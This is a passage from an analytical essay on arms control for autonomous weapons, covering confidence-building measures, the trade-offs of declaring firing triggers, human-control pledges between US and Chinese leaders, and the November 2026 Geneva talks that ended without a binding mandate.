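During the Cold War, governments also used confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation rather than limits on weapons. European states still exchange photographs and data on major weapons under an agreement called the Vienna Document. Altmann would extend such exchanges to uncrewed weapons and let foreign observers watch manoeuvres. The neighbour would then know how many vehicles the fleet has, but not under what conditions they fire.

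Agreements about behaviour are easier to check than agreements about software, because each side can observe the other's conduct. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that their warships would not simulate attacks by aiming weapons at each other's ships. A captain could see whether the other side was complying. Two countries with uncrewed fleets could agree on a minimum distance and a ban on jamming. If both sides had kept either rule, it would have stopped the exchange that began with sonar and ended with missiles.

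Suppose the vehicles must stay ten nautical miles apart and neither fleet reacts to anything more than two miles away. Two vehicles approaching each other at ten knots each would break the rule 24 minutes before either reacted, which is long enough for officers to telephone each other. Without that margin, a hotline is of little use, because machines that reply every ten seconds will have finished before anyone answers. The rule would work less well underwater, because a vehicle can't keep its distance from something it hasn't detected, and a navy that announces where its vehicles are gives up their concealment.

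States could also notify each other of exercises and missile tests. The Norwegian rocket launch of 1995 showed that a notice is useless if it doesn't reach the people on watch. With a preset trigger, the notice would have to reach the machine. But if the fleet holds fire whenever the neighbour announces an exercise, the neighbour can announce one before attacking.

Declaring the trigger itself would have the largest benefits and the largest drawbacks. Suppose that 5% of harmless warships test a targeting radar near the coast and 80% of attackers use one. An attacker is then 16 times as likely as a harmless warship to emit a radar signal. If the fleet's owner announces that such signals count as hostile, harmless captains will mostly leave the radar off. If only 0.5% still test it, the ratio rises to 160. But attackers can read the announcement too. If only 8% of them now use the radar, the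 ratio falls back to 16, and a fleet that relies on this sign will miss 92% of attacks. A third country could also imitate the neighbour's radar to make the fleet fire.

The owner therefore loses least by publishing the signs that an attacker cannot avoid, such as launching a missile. It could keep the other signs secret and announce only which behaviour is safe, for instance that the fleet will not fire on a ship that stays below 15 knots with its targeting radar off. This would protect honest crews, but an attacker would also learn how to get close. If the owner kept the whole fleet secret, it could not deter anyone, as with Perimeter.

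### Promises about human control

Governments have so far agreed on principles but not on ways to check compliance. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two months earlier, 61 states had supported a non-binding "Blueprint for Action" at a summit on military AI in Seoul, which included a similar principle. Erskine and Miller see very little inclination anywhere to automate the decision completely, so the two presidents probably gave up little by making the promise. The promise is also vague enough to allow a good deal of automation. For example, a duty officer with a three-point checklist, as in Hoffman's account of Perimeter, could count as human control.

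In the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), the group's director, Daryl Kimball, warns that faster processing may weaken human oversight of nuclear plans as well as the final decision. The association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the principle into operational safeguards. Fujimoto and Benz propose that states agree on which parts of a military AI system, such as its code, training data or logs, others may inspect. They also suggest tamper-resistant monitoring of the computing power that military AI uses, if research confirms that more computing means more risk. This might reveal a large battle management system, but it would miss a simple trigger like Perimeter, which needed only early 1980s electronics.

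On November 19, 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and apparently reached an agreement on AI that went beyond nuclear weapons. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (News, *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions*, 2026). He also said both sides agree "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). The Chinese account was more general. The state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi had called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

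As Bessent describes it, the understanding covers the start of a war, which makes it unusual and potentially important. But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how it would work. It is unclear whether sinking two warships would count as a "major" action. "Involved" is even less clear, since the owner of the underwater fleet could argue that a human was involved when the minister signed the activation order. The understanding would rule out preset triggers only if it required a human decision at the time of the attack.

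### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The main negotiations on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 128-party treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The treaty's seventh review conference ended in Geneva early on November 21, 2026. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. Decisions require consensus, so any country could block the proposal.

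*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a critical account from a group that supports a treaty, describes how the text changed. A proposed "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the draft still contained a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was no longer in the draft.

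The result is a mandate for a group of government experts to develop an instrument in 2027 and 2028. According to A News, they are to recommend in 2028 whether it should be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a "significant achievement", although the secretary-general had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted a missed opportunity. Both reactions are reasonable, because the experts can now move from discussion to drafting, but Russia or the United States can still block a binding version in 2028.

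Nearly 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN 'killer robots' talks end without binding agreement, militaries resist*. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, which summarises a Guardian report, adds that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred a non-binding agreement, and that China was willing to support a new protocol.

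Opponents of a treaty argue that international humanitarian law (*jus in bello*) already applies to every weapon. Supporters of military autonomy add that autonomous weapons react faster than people, may make fewer mistakes, and keep soldiers out of danger. Those who want a treaty reply that these weapons raise new problems, because the person who activates one may not know what, when, or where it will strike. Existing law does apply, but it doesn't settle how an operator can check a target that the weapon will choose later. A treaty could settle that.

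Supporters of a treaty also have to explain how anyone would enforce it. Altmann observed in 2024 that verification had received little attention in their debate. Gubrud and Altmann note that states regularly respect some bans that have no compliance measures, such as those on expanding bullets and blinding lasers. This is only partly reassuring, because those weapons offer much less military advantage than a defence that reacts in a fraction of a second.

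States could also pursue an agreement through the UN General Assembly, which does not need consensus. In October 2026, 163 states in its disarmament committee supported a call to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons. States also negotiated the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines outside the convention, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it. A treaty on autonomous weapons might likewise fail to bind the countries most able to build them.

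### Rules for fighting wars but not for starting them

Even if the experts produce a strong protocol in 2028 and every state accepts it, it might not cover the underwater fleet's most dangerous mistake. Erskine and Miller point out that international talks on military AI concentrate on how states fight and have rarely considered the decision to go to war. The new mandate fits this pattern because it concerns how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. The fleet could obey that law and still start a war by sinking two warships in innocent passage.

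A protocol that banned any weapon from firing without a human order would cover the fleet, whatever its purpose. Gubrud and Altmann's 2013 proposal requires a human decision each time a robotic weapon uses force, but Altmann's 2024 version requires human control of attacks "in armed conflict", so it is unclear whether it covers a launch that starts a conflict.

Erskine and Miller give several reasons for the gap. Governments guard their freedom to decide on war, and they make these decisions in secret. Software that only advises leaders does not look like a weapon, and the problem still seems speculative. The gap has narrowed slightly. The Seoul blueprint lists miscalculation, escalation and a lower threshold for conflict among the risks of military AI, and refers to the UN Charter as well as humanitarian law. In December 2024 the General Assembly asked for views on military AI beyond autonomous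 weapons (Resolution 79/239), and the secretary-general reported on the replies in June 2025.

The UN Charter already regulates the start of a war, whether a person or a machine fires first. But lawyers still disagree about whether it excuses a reasonable mistake, and it sets no standard for how strong the evidence must be before a machine fires.
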